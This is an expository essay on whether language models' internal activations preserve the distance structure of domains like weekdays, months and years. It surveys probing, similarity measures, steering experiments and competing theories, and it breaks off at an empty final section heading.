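# Do Learned Representations Inherit the Distance Structure of Their Domain?

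## What it means for a network to preserve distances

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through many arithmetic steps. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers that govern these steps over many examples until the outputs are good. A large language model is a neural network trained mainly to predict the next piece of a text. Such a network computes many intermediate numbers, and researchers who plot them often see familiar arrangements, such as the days of the week around a loop, years along a curve, or cities in something like a map.

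How closely these arrangements match the things they represent is largely a question about distance. Tuesday is one day from Monday and Thursday is three. Inside the network, Thursday might be three times as far from Monday as Tuesday is, or merely farther, or neither. Which of these is true matters for understanding what networks learn from their data. It also matters for auditing, since an inspector who could predict the internal arrangement from a calendar or an atlas might notice when something is in the wrong place. The phrase "the network preserves distances" can refer to claims of very different strength.

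### Activations, centroids and probes

A network is made of layers, each of which takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced and computes a new list. The list that a layer computes at one position in the input is called an activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, an activation has 4,096 numbers. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper and three fix a point in a room, so 4,096 numbers fix a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The ordinary formula for the distance between two points works there too. Neuroscientists describe brain activity in the same way. In *Representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) treat each neuron as one dimension and each pattern of activity as one point, and take the arrangement of the points to define the representation.

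The activation for the word "Wednesday" varies with the rest of the prompt, so researchers usually use a centroid, the average activation over many inputs that share one value of a concept. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations of all questions with the same answer, which produced seven centroids, one for each day. The Wednesday centroid, for example, includes both two days after Monday and three days after Sunday. Averaging removes what is peculiar to each question, but it also hides how widely the individual activations scatter, so the centroids can be neatly arranged even when the activations for different days overlap.

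The simplest measure of distance between two such points is Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between them. Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a smooth curve through the centroids and measured along it. Such a curve (or a surface, for a concept with two dimensions) is called a representation manifold, and the length of the shortest path that stays on it is the on-manifold distance. Euclidean distance is like the length of a straight tunnel through the Earth between two cities, and on-manifold distance is like the length of a flight between them over its surface.

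A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some quantity from activations, such as the latitude of a city mentioned in the text. A linear probe can use only a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. This restriction matters because, as *Use and usability* (2026) points out, a complicated enough decoder could already identify an object from activity in the retina, where the information is present but not in a form that the next stage could easily use. A linear probe is a rough stand-in for what the next layer can pick up. Its score still has to be compared with a baseline that uses simple features of the input and no activations.

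### Matching relations instead of things

A metric assigns a distance to every pair of items. The distance is zero when the two items are the same and positive otherwise, it is equal in both directions, and going through a third item is never shorter than going directly. Calendar distance, which counts days the shorter way round the week, is a metric, and its only values between different days are 1, 2 and 3. For cities, the obvious choice is distance in kilometres. Where the domain distance rests on human judgement, as with colours, a metric is an idealisation. Amos Tversky reported in 1977 that people's judgements of how similar two items are often depend on which item is compared to which.

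In 1970, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman described what it would take for internal representations to match such distances. They argued that the representation of a square should be closer to that of a rectangle than to that of a green flash, but need not itself be square. They called this second-order isomorphism, meaning that the relations among the representations match the relations among the things they represent. *Renewing the respect for similarity* contrasts it with first-order isomorphism, in which each representation resembles its own object, and argues that this kind of resemblance only postpones the problem of making sense of the object.

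Checking whether a network preserves distances means comparing two tables. One lists the domain distance between every pair of items, and the other lists the distance between their activations. For the seven days of the week, each table covers 21 pairs. How closely the tables must agree depends on which of the five claims below is being made. The claims are listed roughly in order of strength.

1. Decodability: a simple probe can recover the value (which day, what latitude) from the activation.
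2. Neighbour preservation: the items closest to a given item in the domain are also the closest to it among the activations.
3. Order preservation: whenever one pair of items is farther apart in the domain than another pair, its activations are farther apart too.
4. Proportionality: activation distances equal domain distances times one constant factor. A mapping that preserves all distances is an isometry, and one that preserves them up to a constant factor is a scaled isometry.
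5. Use: the network's later computation depends on the distances, so that changing them changes the output.

If distances in the network are proportional to distances in the domain, their order is preserved, which in turn preserves nearest neighbours. The other two claims fit less neatly into this sequence. A linear probe can succeed even when almost none of the distances are right. Whether the network uses the distances is a causal question, so its answer could depend on badly distorted distances or be unaffected by perfectly proportional ones.

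### Seven days on a circle

If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the straight-line distance between two days k steps apart is 2 sin(πk/7). For one, two and three steps, this is about 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95, a ratio of 1 : 1.80 : 2.25. These distances preserve the order of the days' separations but not their proportions. Thursday should be three times as far from Monday as Tuesday is, but it is only a little over twice as far. Measured along the circle, the distances are about 0.90, 1.80 and 2.69, a ratio of 1 : 2 : 3.

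No arrangement of the seven days can make straight-line distances exactly proportional to distances around the week. Suppose Tuesday lies one unit from Monday, Wednesday one unit from Tuesday, and Wednesday two units from Monday. Tuesday must then lie exactly halfway between Monday and Wednesday. By the same argument, Wednesday lies halfway between Tuesday and Thursday, and continuing through the week puts all seven days on a straight line, with Sunday six units from Monday instead of one. This holds in 4,096 dimensions as well as in two. For the days of the week, a scaled isometry therefore has to use distance along a curve.

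On-manifold distance can also mislead, because measuring it requires a curve that visits the points in some order, and taking that order from the calendar builds in part of the result. Seven random points in a space of thousands of dimensions lie at almost equal distances from one another, so their arrangement doesn't resemble a week. But if we label them as days and join them with straight segments in a closed loop, in calendar order, every step has nearly the same length. The distances along the loop between days one, two and three steps apart are then very close to 1 : 2 : 3. On-manifold proportionality therefore counts as evidence only where the straight-line distances already put neighbouring days next to each other.

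### Decodable coordinates, ruined distances

Now put Monday at the rightmost point of the circle and stretch the whole figure tenfold in the horizontal direction. The table follows Wednesday.

| Pair | Days apart | Straight line, circle | Along the circle | Straight line, stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday–Thursday | 1 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 6.81 |
| Wednesday–Friday | 2 | 1.56 | 1.80 | 6.93 |
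| Wednesday–Saturday | 3 | 1.95 | 2.69 | 1.95 |

After the stretch, Wednesday's nearest neighbour is Saturday, although no day is farther from it on the calendar. A linear probe can still recover both original coordinates exactly by dividing the horizontal one by ten. More generally, if an invertible linear map A turns each activation h into Ah, a probe with weights w gives the same readout as before when its weights are changed to (A⁻¹)ᵀw. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, classify common measurements by which transformations preserve them. Every invertible linear map preserves linear readouts. Only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling preserve angles and the order and ratios of distances, and uniform scaling still changes absolute distances.

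With few items, successful decoding is very weak evidence about distances. Seven centroids in thousands of dimensions will almost always be linearly independent, so some linear map sends them to any seven points we choose. A linear probe trained only on the centroids for the days of the week can therefore reproduce the correct arrangement of the days, or a shuffled one, without error. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) likewise proved, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, that a similarity score unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same value for all representations whose data points are linearly independent. The natural check is to test the probe on items left out of its training.

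Real systems can also distinguish items without preserving the distances between them. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe a brain-imaging study by Brouwer and Heeger in which colours could be told apart from activity in V1, an early visual area, but their arrangement resembled perceptual colour space only in the later area V4. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) trained linear probes to sort colour descriptions into warm and cool, and reached 96.7% accuracy in the model Mistral-7B. Across the models they studied, the match with CIELAB, a colour space whose distances approximate perceived differences, mostly scored between 0 and 0.2 on a scale that ends at 1. Sorting warm from cool takes only one boundary, so high probe accuracy does not establish that a model arranges colours like a colour wheel.

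A network's behaviour also doesn't determine the distances between its representations. Kornblith and colleagues note that applying an invertible matrix to the activations of one layer and its inverse to the weights of the next leaves the output unchanged, so in principle the same function is compatible with many different geometries. In practice, the geometry that results from training is not a random one of these. The course of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, depends on how activations are scaled, and Kornblith and colleagues found that networks with different random starting points end up with similar main directions of variation and hence similar distances between examples. This is a reason to take distances seriously as an empirical regularity. Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of one trained network is a fact about that network, but they ask for evidence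 that it is stable across training runs before anyone attributes it to something more general.

They also show that measured distances depend on where in the network one measures them. Attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on other positions in the text, multiplies a list of "query" numbers by a list of "key" numbers. Doubling every query and halving every key changes no output, and more elaborate distortions cancel in the same way. Distances among keys therefore depend partly on arbitrary details of how the network stores them. These changes do not affect the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to.

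Decoding is separate from geometry only for probes that may use weights of any size. Researchers usually penalise large weights, and a probe under such a penalty has trouble reading a coordinate that the activations encode only faintly. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, worked out the connection between decoding and geometry. They also considered the Procrustes distance, roughly the mismatch that remains after rotating one set of points to fit another as closely as possible. A small Procrustes distance implies that the best linear readouts from the two sets are close on average. The converse fails in general, though it does hold when the activations vary along only a few directions.

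### Measuring the match

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the entries of the two distance tables, often by rank so that only the order counts. Researchers developed it for comparing brains with models, and *Higher-order Comparisons of Sentence Encoder Representations* (2019) applied it to language encoders. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of inner products instead of distances, where the inner product of two activations is the sum of their entries multiplied pair by pair. If X and Y hold two sets of activations for the same items, with the averages subtracted, linear CKA is

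‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotation and uniform scaling. Harvey and colleagues showed that it equals the average agreement between the best penalised linear readouts from X and from Y, over a wide range of possible targets. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) gives a picture: it takes a table of distances and searches for an arrangement of points, usually in two or three dimensions, that reproduces the table as nearly as possible.

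The week on a circle shows that these scores are easy to over-read. On the perfect circle, the ordinary correlation between straight-line and calendar distance is 0.99 and the rank correlation is exactly 1, even though the longest straight-line distance is a quarter shorter than proportionality requires. On the stretched circle, with Wednesday next to Saturday, the rank correlation with the calendar is still 0.60 and the linear CKA with the original circle is 0.71. Flattening the circle onto a line would also give a CKA of 0.71. A representation can therefore get a middling score when its neighbours are badly wrong, and even a near-perfect score does not establish a scaled isometry. Loyola and colleagues cite earlier findings that CKA can disagree with other measures, and they use their own values only to compare layers.

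Chance also produces agreement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, calculated that two unrelated arrangements of n items share on average a fraction k/(n − 1) of their k nearest neighbours. For the seven days of the week and two neighbours per day, that is one third. For CKA, the chance level rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items, so a wide network can look well aligned by chance. Picking the best of many layers inflates the score further. To correct for this, they shuffle the labels many times, repeat the whole analysis including the choice of layer, and count only what exceeds the shuffled scores. The days of the week have 360 distinct orders around a circle, and a random order has a 1 in 360 chance of being correct. Finding the correct order in a network is therefore fairly good evidence that the network represents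 it, but does not test the spacing between days.

After applying this correction, Gröger and colleagues found that image and language models still matched in which items were close together, but no longer in the local distances between them. The study compared models only with each other, not with a calendar or map, but it does show that neighbours can be preserved at scale without distances staying proportional.

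### Whether the distances do any work

All of these scores are correlations, and showing that a network uses these distances requires an intervention. The common one is steering, which means changing an activation in the middle of a run and observing the effect on the output. Wurgaft and colleagues began with correlations. For weekdays, on-manifold distance between centroids correlated at 0.99 with on-manifold distance between the model's outputs (the probabilities it assigns to each day), compared with 0.89 for straight-line distance. For people's ages, the figures were 0.999 and 0.36. These correlations are with the model's outputs, not with the calendar. And when two fitted curves pass through their points in the same known order, that shared order alone produces some of the agreement, as it does with the random points above.

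Their steering experiment is harder to dismiss. They moved an activation from one day's centroid to another's in 50 steps, once along the straight line and once along the curve. Probability passed through the days in between in order along the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line. The outputs also strayed less from those the model gives without steering when the activation followed the curve, with an average deviation of 0.34, compared with 0.93 on the line.

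This is good evidence that position on the curve affects the answer, but weaker evidence that length along the curve does. If the later layers only picked the nearest day, moving gradually along the curve from Tuesday to Friday would still produce Wednesday and then Thursday, however unevenly the days were spaced.

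## The view that networks mirror the structure of the world

A language model can represent the days of the week as a loop even though nobody built a calendar into it. The most direct explanation is that the week is a cycle, and a network trained on data from a world with cycles develops cycles too. The fullest recent defence of this view is Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026), a set of posts from a company that studies the internals of neural networks. The first post, *The World Inside Neural Networks*, gathers examples from many kinds of model: days and months in loops, years along curves, the layout of objects in image models, and the tree of life in a model trained on genomes.

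Goodfire's explanation starts from the fact that all training data comes from a structured world. A network has a large but limited number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so training favours internal arrangements that capture the regularities in the data efficiently. Months that are close together in the year tend to appear in similar contexts, and an efficient model of this pattern arranges the months in a cycle.

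A language model learns about the world only through text, so both this argument and the theory that the geometry comes from co-occurrence statistics imply that the model learns the geometry from text. Their predictions differ when the text covers a domain unevenly. If people write far more about some years than others, a network that mirrors the calendar should still space the years evenly, but one that mirrors the text might not.

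Goodfire also trained a network without any text, on a simulation of a car rolling in a valley. The network learned to predict the next picture of the scene from the scene's current state and a push to the left or right. Activations for different positions of the car formed a string, with neighbouring positions next to each other, and moving an activation along the string moved the car smoothly in the predicted picture. This is good evidence that the network uses the string to represent position, but weaker evidence about where the string comes from. Pictures of the car in neighbouring positions also look alike, so a network that only copied the similarity between pictures could produce a string too. Goodfire did not compare lengths along the string with distances on the slope.

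In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed a bolder version of this view, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argued that as networks grow and learn more varied tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from images or text. Their main evidence was that more capable language models matched image models better in which items they represented as close together. They reasoned that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, that larger networks are more likely to find these, and that training tends to produce simple solutions. "Reality" here is itself statistical, since in the idealised case they analysed mathematically, the networks converge on a table of how often events occur together.

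Later tests have weakened the hypothesis where it concerns distance. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance, image and language models still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on local distances. If two networks each preserved the distances of the same domain up to a constant factor, their distances would also match each other up to a constant factor. So either at least one kind of model does not preserve the domain's distances, or captioned images have no single set of distances for both to preserve.

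### From nearby values to whole distances

Neither argument explains how distances inside a network could become proportional to distances in the domain. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) work out conditions under which this would happen. They define a feature as a metric space, a set of values z with a distance d between them. For dates, the values lie on a circle and d is the number of days between them, going the shorter way round the year. For years of the twentieth century, the values lie on a line and d is the difference between them.

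Their first assumption is that each value z has its own direction φ(z) in activation space, and that φ(z) changes continuously with z. They scale each φ(z) to length 1, so only its direction matters. If the set of values is closed and bounded, this guarantees that a circle of values becomes a loop and a line segment becomes a curve that never crosses itself. It doesn't determine the spacing, so if the values are months, July and August could take up half of the loop.

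The second assumption concerns cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Modell and colleagues assume that for values close to each other, cosine similarity depends only on the distance between them:

cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d(z, z′)²),

where g is a smooth function that falls as its input rises from zero. For two directions of length 1, the squared straight-line distance between them is 2 − 2cos(φ(z), φ(z′)). When d is small, g(d²) is approximately 1 + g′(0)d², where the slope g′(0) is negative. Substituting gives

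‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖ ≈ √(−2g′(0)) · d(z, z′).

Each small step in the domain thus becomes a small step in activation space, scaled by the same constant factor. To measure a long path, we can cut it into many small steps and add up their lengths. The error in each step shrinks with the square of its length, so the total error vanishes as the steps get smaller. The length of any path on the representation manifold is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times the length of the matching path in the domain. Shortest paths then match shortest paths, so the mapping is a scaled isometry for on-manifold distance.

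A perfect circle of radius 1 satisfies the assumption. Two points separated by an arc of length d have cosine similarity cos d, so g(x) = cos √x, g′(0) = −1/2, and the constant factor is 1. The cosine similarities between nearby points are enough to recover distances all the way around the circle, even though cosine similarity is not proportional to distance.

The proof depends mostly on the second assumption, which requires the same function g everywhere, so that one year's difference lowers the similarity by as much in 1905 as in 1995. This already assumes even spacing at short range, and the theorem extends it to long range. The theorem does not explain why training should produce even spacing. It also does not cover features with only a few separate values, because no continuous path leads from one value to the next. It applies to the seven days of the week only if we treat them as samples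 from a continuous cycle. The theory is testable only if we fix the domain distance d before seeing the activations, because otherwise we can make almost any smooth curve fit by measuring distance along it.

Modell and colleagues tested it on dates and colour names in an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns text into 3,072 numbers, and on years in GPT-2 small, an early language model. For the years, they used activations from which earlier researchers had isolated the part that encodes the year. To estimate on-manifold distance, they linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route between points through these links. The links depend only on the activations, so this method avoids the problem with curves fitted in calendar order.

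For dates, distance along the manifold had a correlation of 0.97 with distance around the year. The paper describes the evidence for colours, with distance measured around the wheel of hues, as weak. The years were in almost perfect order along their curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were farther apart than earlier ones. Replacing each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, raised the correlation between distances to 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

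That result fits poorly with the simplest version of the mirror view. The network preserved the order of the years, but its spacing was closer to how remote each year seems from the present than to the calendar. This spacing could reflect another fact about the world, or how much people write about recent years. The logarithmic scale was chosen after the calendar had failed, so the high correlation shows that the scale describes the spacing well, but not that anyone could have predicted it.

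For the dates and colours, the fit also depended on first reducing the embeddings to a few main directions of variation. The discarded directions often had clear structure too, so the full distances between embeddings reflect more than the calendar or the colour wheel. The links between neighbours can also create false shortcuts across the manifold, which, according to the paper, researchers often have to remove by hand.

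### Predicting the shape in advance

A stronger test is to derive the geometry before looking inside the network. Shai, Marzen and colleagues did this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) for networks trained on artificial sequences. Each sequence was generated by a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between a few hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a symbol at each step. The rules of probability determine how a reader who sees only the symbols should infer the current state.

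One of their examples repeats a cycle of three symbols: a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Suppose a reader starts with no idea of the position in the cycle and sees a 1. The fixed 1 always produces a 1, the random bit does so half the time, and the fixed 0 never does. The reader should now give probability 2/3 to having seen the fixed 1 and 1/3 to having seen the random bit. If the next symbol is also a 1, the first must have been the fixed 1 and the second the random bit, so a 0 comes next.

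The list of probabilities that the reader assigns to the hidden states is a belief state. If η is the current belief state, written as a row of numbers, then after symbol x it becomes

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state, and **1** is a column of ones, so that the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Applying the rule to every possible sequence fills in a pattern of points. For a process named Mess3 the pattern is a fractal, which nobody would expect to find in a network by accident.

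Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol of Mess3. They fitted a linear probe from its 64-number activations to the belief states, and the probe's outputs formed the fractal. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the probe on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the outputs collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

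In Mess3, similar belief states also give similar predictions for the next symbol, so the network might have represented only its predictions. A second process makes it possible to test this, because some of its belief states differ but predict the same next symbol. (The same happens in the three-symbol cycle, where 0 and 1 are equally likely both at the start and after the sequence 1, 0, although the reader knows more in the second case.) Distances between the belief states that the probe recovered matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. The probe needed the combined activations of all layers to reach 0.95.

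This is the best evidence that a theory can predict a network's geometry in detail, but it concerns distances measured after a linear probe has transformed the activations. The probe could recover the triangle just as well if the activations stretched it tenfold in one direction. Shai and colleagues also cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which solves the second task perfectly without representing belief states linearly. The task therefore doesn't require a linear representation, and trained networks have one as a result of training. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks use the belief states to make their predictions.

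Belief states also don't explain why weekdays form a loop. The corners of the triangle are all equally far apart, as are those of its equivalent for any number of states. So if the days were hidden states, certainty about Monday would be as far from certainty about Tuesday as from certainty about Thursday. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) therefore asked separately how a network arranges the states themselves.

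Jerpelea had the language model Gemma-2-2B write ordinary-looking text while pushing its activations in one of eight unrelated directions, each assigned a place on a ring. At each token (a word or piece of a word), the direction stayed the same with 95% probability and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours. A smaller network was then trained from scratch on this text, and its centroids (average activations) for the eight directions formed a ring in the right order. But much of this was an artefact. Shortly after a switch, activations may still carry traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour, so averaging pulls neighbouring centroids together. The same problem could affect centroids for weekdays in ordinary text, where people often mention one weekday soon after another.

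When Jerpelea used only the text before the first switch, the ring vanished from the two main axes of variation, though a weaker one remained. The best-fitting circle in the true order accounted for 38% of the variation among the centroids, more than a circle in any of the other 2,519 possible orders. The average over all orders is always 2/7, about 29%, so the order is well supported but the ring is a small part of the geometry. The ring did not appear in a control network whose training text jumped between the eight directions at random. The directions had nothing in common beforehand, so the ring must come from how the hidden state moves. Whether the network mirrors the world or the text depends on whether one considers the hidden state part of the world or part of the text.

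### Beliefs in full-sized language models

For ordinary language models, researchers have mostly found the shape by examining activations. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly matched the distribution. When the researchers varied the distribution's mean, the activations traced a smooth curve, and when they varied its spread, the activations traced another. Adding the two curves together did not reproduce the activations when both mean and spread changed.

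They also compared the model with an ideal observer, which updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and assumes that one fixed distribution produced all the numbers. After 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, the researchers switched the mean to 700. After 100 more numbers, this observer would still expect a mean of about 336, because the old numbers outweigh the new ones. The model's mean moved to 700 much faster, while its spread widened and took about 300 tokens to settle. This rules out that observer as a description of the model, but not Bayesian updating in general, since an observer who expected occasional changes would also adapt quickly. The predicted geometry depends on which hidden process one assumes, and nobody knows the right one for natural text.

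Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the larger model Gemma-2-9B for triangles and similar shapes without assuming a process. Five of the 13 candidates passed a test of whether position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. None of three randomly assembled candidates passed. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. Only one of the five had corners with clear enough meanings to qualify for a steering test. It had the highest steering score of any candidate, 0.42, but one of the random candidates scored 0.36.

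### The same output from orderly and disorderly networks

People who hold the mirror view assume that a network that performs well has captured the structure behind its data. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) challenges this assumption with pairs of networks that produce the same picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so one picture shows its output for every possible input. Each internal neuron's output can be drawn as a picture in the same way.

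The first network of each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing which ones to mutate further. Kumar and colleagues took the network for one of the site's best-known images, a skull, and converted it to a standard layered form. They made the second network by replacing the weights with random ones and using gradient descent to train it to reproduce the skull. The two networks' final images look identical. In the bred network, the pictures produced by individual neurons are symmetrical from the early layers on, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained network, these pictures are irregular patchworks, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing a weight distorts the whole image.

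The second kind of internals is called a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what should be one concept, here the two halves of a face, and entangled because these parts interfere with unrelated ones. The paper's hypothesis is that conventional training tends to produce such representations, including in large language models. The two networks also differ in their internal distances. If a neuron's picture is symmetrical, a pixel and its mirror image produce the same activation in it. The bred network therefore places matching points of the face close together internally, while the trained network keeps them apart until the end.

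The trained network might contain the same order in a different coordinate system, where looking at single neurons would not reveal it. But the disorder remained when the authors re-examined the activations along their main directions of variation and when they changed the weights in random directions. The experiment is still limited to three images, a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and the authors judged the order mostly by eye. The trained networks were also given every pixel they had to produce, so they never had to generalise, which is where learning the symmetry would have helped.

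The evidence from language models is thinner. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts but failed three times with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. According to the paper, GPT-4 could have a single procedure for adding or more separate ones than GPT-3, and behaviour alone can't settle which.

Even so, the experiment weakens one argument for the mirror view. Kornblith and colleagues found that trained networks with different random starting points develop similar distances, and proponents of the Platonic hypothesis take such agreement as a sign of a shared reality. Kumar and colleagues instead compared a trained network with a bred one. Networks that share a training method could agree and still all be disorderly in the same way.

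Two later studies suggest that gradient descent doesn't have to produce this disorder. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of the bred networks and retrained only the weights, which produced partly symmetrical internals. Removing near-duplicate neurons from a fully connected network also helped, but only at certain depths, which differed from image to image. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), who include two of the hypothesis's originators, added a second network that learns to compress the first one's activations, and trained the first to make its activations easy to compress. This made the butterfly network more symmetrical, though not from every random starting point.

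Sheppard and colleagues also trained transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after 96, and held back half of the problems. With the added compression, the median time to solve the held-back problems fell from 98,000 training steps to 8,000. The network without it, trained by ordinary gradient descent with a penalty on large weights, also developed highly regular internal patterns, which became clear as it learned to solve problems it had never seen. That fits Goodfire's argument that order comes from the need to capture many cases compactly, although the arithmetic and picture networks differ in both architecture and task.

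## The view that the geometry comes from patterns in the training data

A language model learns about the months from sentences that mention them. In Wikipedia, January appears near February and December more often than near August. According to the second explanation, regularities like this are enough to produce the loops, curves and maps. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) worked this out in the most detail in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They proved their results for word embeddings, a very simple kind of language model, and then checked whether larger models have similar geometry.

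A word embedding model gives every word one fixed list of numbers, whatever sentence the word appears in. Models such as word2vec (2013) learn these lists only from co-occurrence statistics. Karkada and colleagues collected the statistics from 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, counting pairs of words up to 16 places apart and giving closer pairs more weight. If P_ij is the share of all pairs that consist of words i and j, and P_i is the overall frequency of word i, the table that matters is

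M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j).

An entry in the table is zero if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they appear together more often. If they appear together twice as often as chance predicts, the entry is 2/3. Because the table corrects for word frequency, a year's position depends on which other words it appears with, and extra text about that year doesn't move it by itself.

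An eigenmode of this table is a pattern that gives each word a number and that multiplication by the table only rescales. The scaling factor λ is its eigenvalue. In earlier work, Karkada and others had shown that training a model like word2vec approximately stores the modes with the largest eigenvalues, one per dimension. The coordinate of word i in dimension μ is √λ_μ φ_μ(i), where φ_μ(i) is the number that mode μ gives to word i. If the embedding has room for every mode and no eigenvalue is negative, the inner product of two words' embeddings is exactly M_ij, so

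‖w_i − w_j‖² = M_ii + M_jj − 2M_ij.

In this ideal case, the text statistics alone fix every distance. The calendar matters only if it shapes the text.

### Why symmetry produces circles

The theory's main assumption is that for words from one domain, such as the months, co-occurrence depends only on how far apart they are:

M_ij = C(d(i, j)),

where d is the domain distance and C is some function of it. January and March should then co-occur as strongly, relative to chance, as August and October. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both words the same distance along the domain changes nothing. Their counts for months and years fit it well.

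For evenly spaced items on a cycle, the assumption determines the modes. Multiplying a pattern by the table replaces each item's number with a weighted sum over all the items, in which the weight depends only on distance. An item a steps ahead therefore gets the same weight as an item a steps behind. If the pattern is a cosine wave, each such pair contributes

cos(k(x + a)) + cos(k(x − a)) = 2 cos(ka) cos(kx),

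which is the original wave times a number that is the same for every x. The whole sum therefore only rescales the wave, which makes it an eigenmode. The same holds for a sine wave, with the same eigenvalue. The first proposition in the paper follows: up to a constant factor, the embedding of an item at position x is

(√λ₁ cos k₁x, √λ₁ sin k₁x, √λ₂ cos k₂x, √λ₂ sin k₂x, …).

Each pair of coordinates is a Fourier feature, which encodes position as a cosine and sine of fixed period. In the pair with the longest period, the months go round a circle once a year. In the next pair, they go round twice a year in a separate plane, and so on. If the first pair has the largest eigenvalue, a plot of the two main directions of variation shows a plain circle.

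Years don't wrap around, so the proof needs a separate argument for them. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially, the modes are still sines and cosines, but their frequencies are no longer whole multiples of one another. The two slowest modes trace an open arc, and the faster ones add ripples to it. Plotting any two modes against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that oscillates at one frequency horizontally and another vertically. Karkada and colleagues found these curves in their embeddings of the years 1700 to 2020.

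A further proposition explains why linear probes work so well on such representations. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, so a probe can rebuild the coordinate from them. On a one-dimensional domain with many evenly spaced items, a probe that uses the R slowest frequencies leaves at most about 6/(π²R) of the coordinate's variance unexplained, or about 10% for six frequencies. This result holds even if the distances between items aren't proportional to anything.

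### The distances between the months

In Wikipedia, the co-occurrence of two months falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them, as exp(−Δ/σ), added up over the repeated years. Karkada and colleagues scale the year to run from −1 to 1, so σ = 0.5 corresponds to three months. For many evenly spaced dates, the squared amplitude of the wave that goes round n times a year is

a_n² = 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²).

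For example, σ = 0.5 gives about 0.29 for the yearly circle, 0.092 for the twice-yearly wave and 0.043 for the next wave. With the exact formula for twelve months, the circle accounts for about 56% of the variation among the months. The twice-yearly wave bends the circle into a saddle, which the paper compares to a Pringle.

The ripples are barely visible in a two-dimensional plot, but they strongly affect distances. The table gives straight-line distances for σ = 0.5, with the distance between neighbouring months set to 1.

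| Months apart | Calendar | Yearly circle only | All waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.93 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.73 | 1.47 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.86 | 1.65 |

July is six times as far from January as February is on the calendar, but only 1.65 times as far in the full embedding. The order is perfect and the proportions are badly off. (In the real counts, the entries for each month paired with itself don't follow the exponential. Correcting them would shift all the squared distances by the same amount, so the last column is an illustration and not a measurement.)

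On-manifold distance has a different problem, because with an exponential similarity the length of the curve depends on how finely we sample it. Modell and colleagues derived their scaled isometry by assuming that similarity is a smooth function of squared distance. An exponential has a sharp peak at zero, so it doesn't meet this assumption. At short range, the straight-line distance between two dates then grows with the square root of the time between them, so dates four days apart are only twice as far from each other as consecutive dates. With σ = 0.5, the loop through the year would be about six times as long measured day by day as measured month by month. Symmetry still makes all the steps between neighbouring months equal. Real embeddings keep a limited number of modes, which smooths the curve.

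### Deleting the months' own statistics

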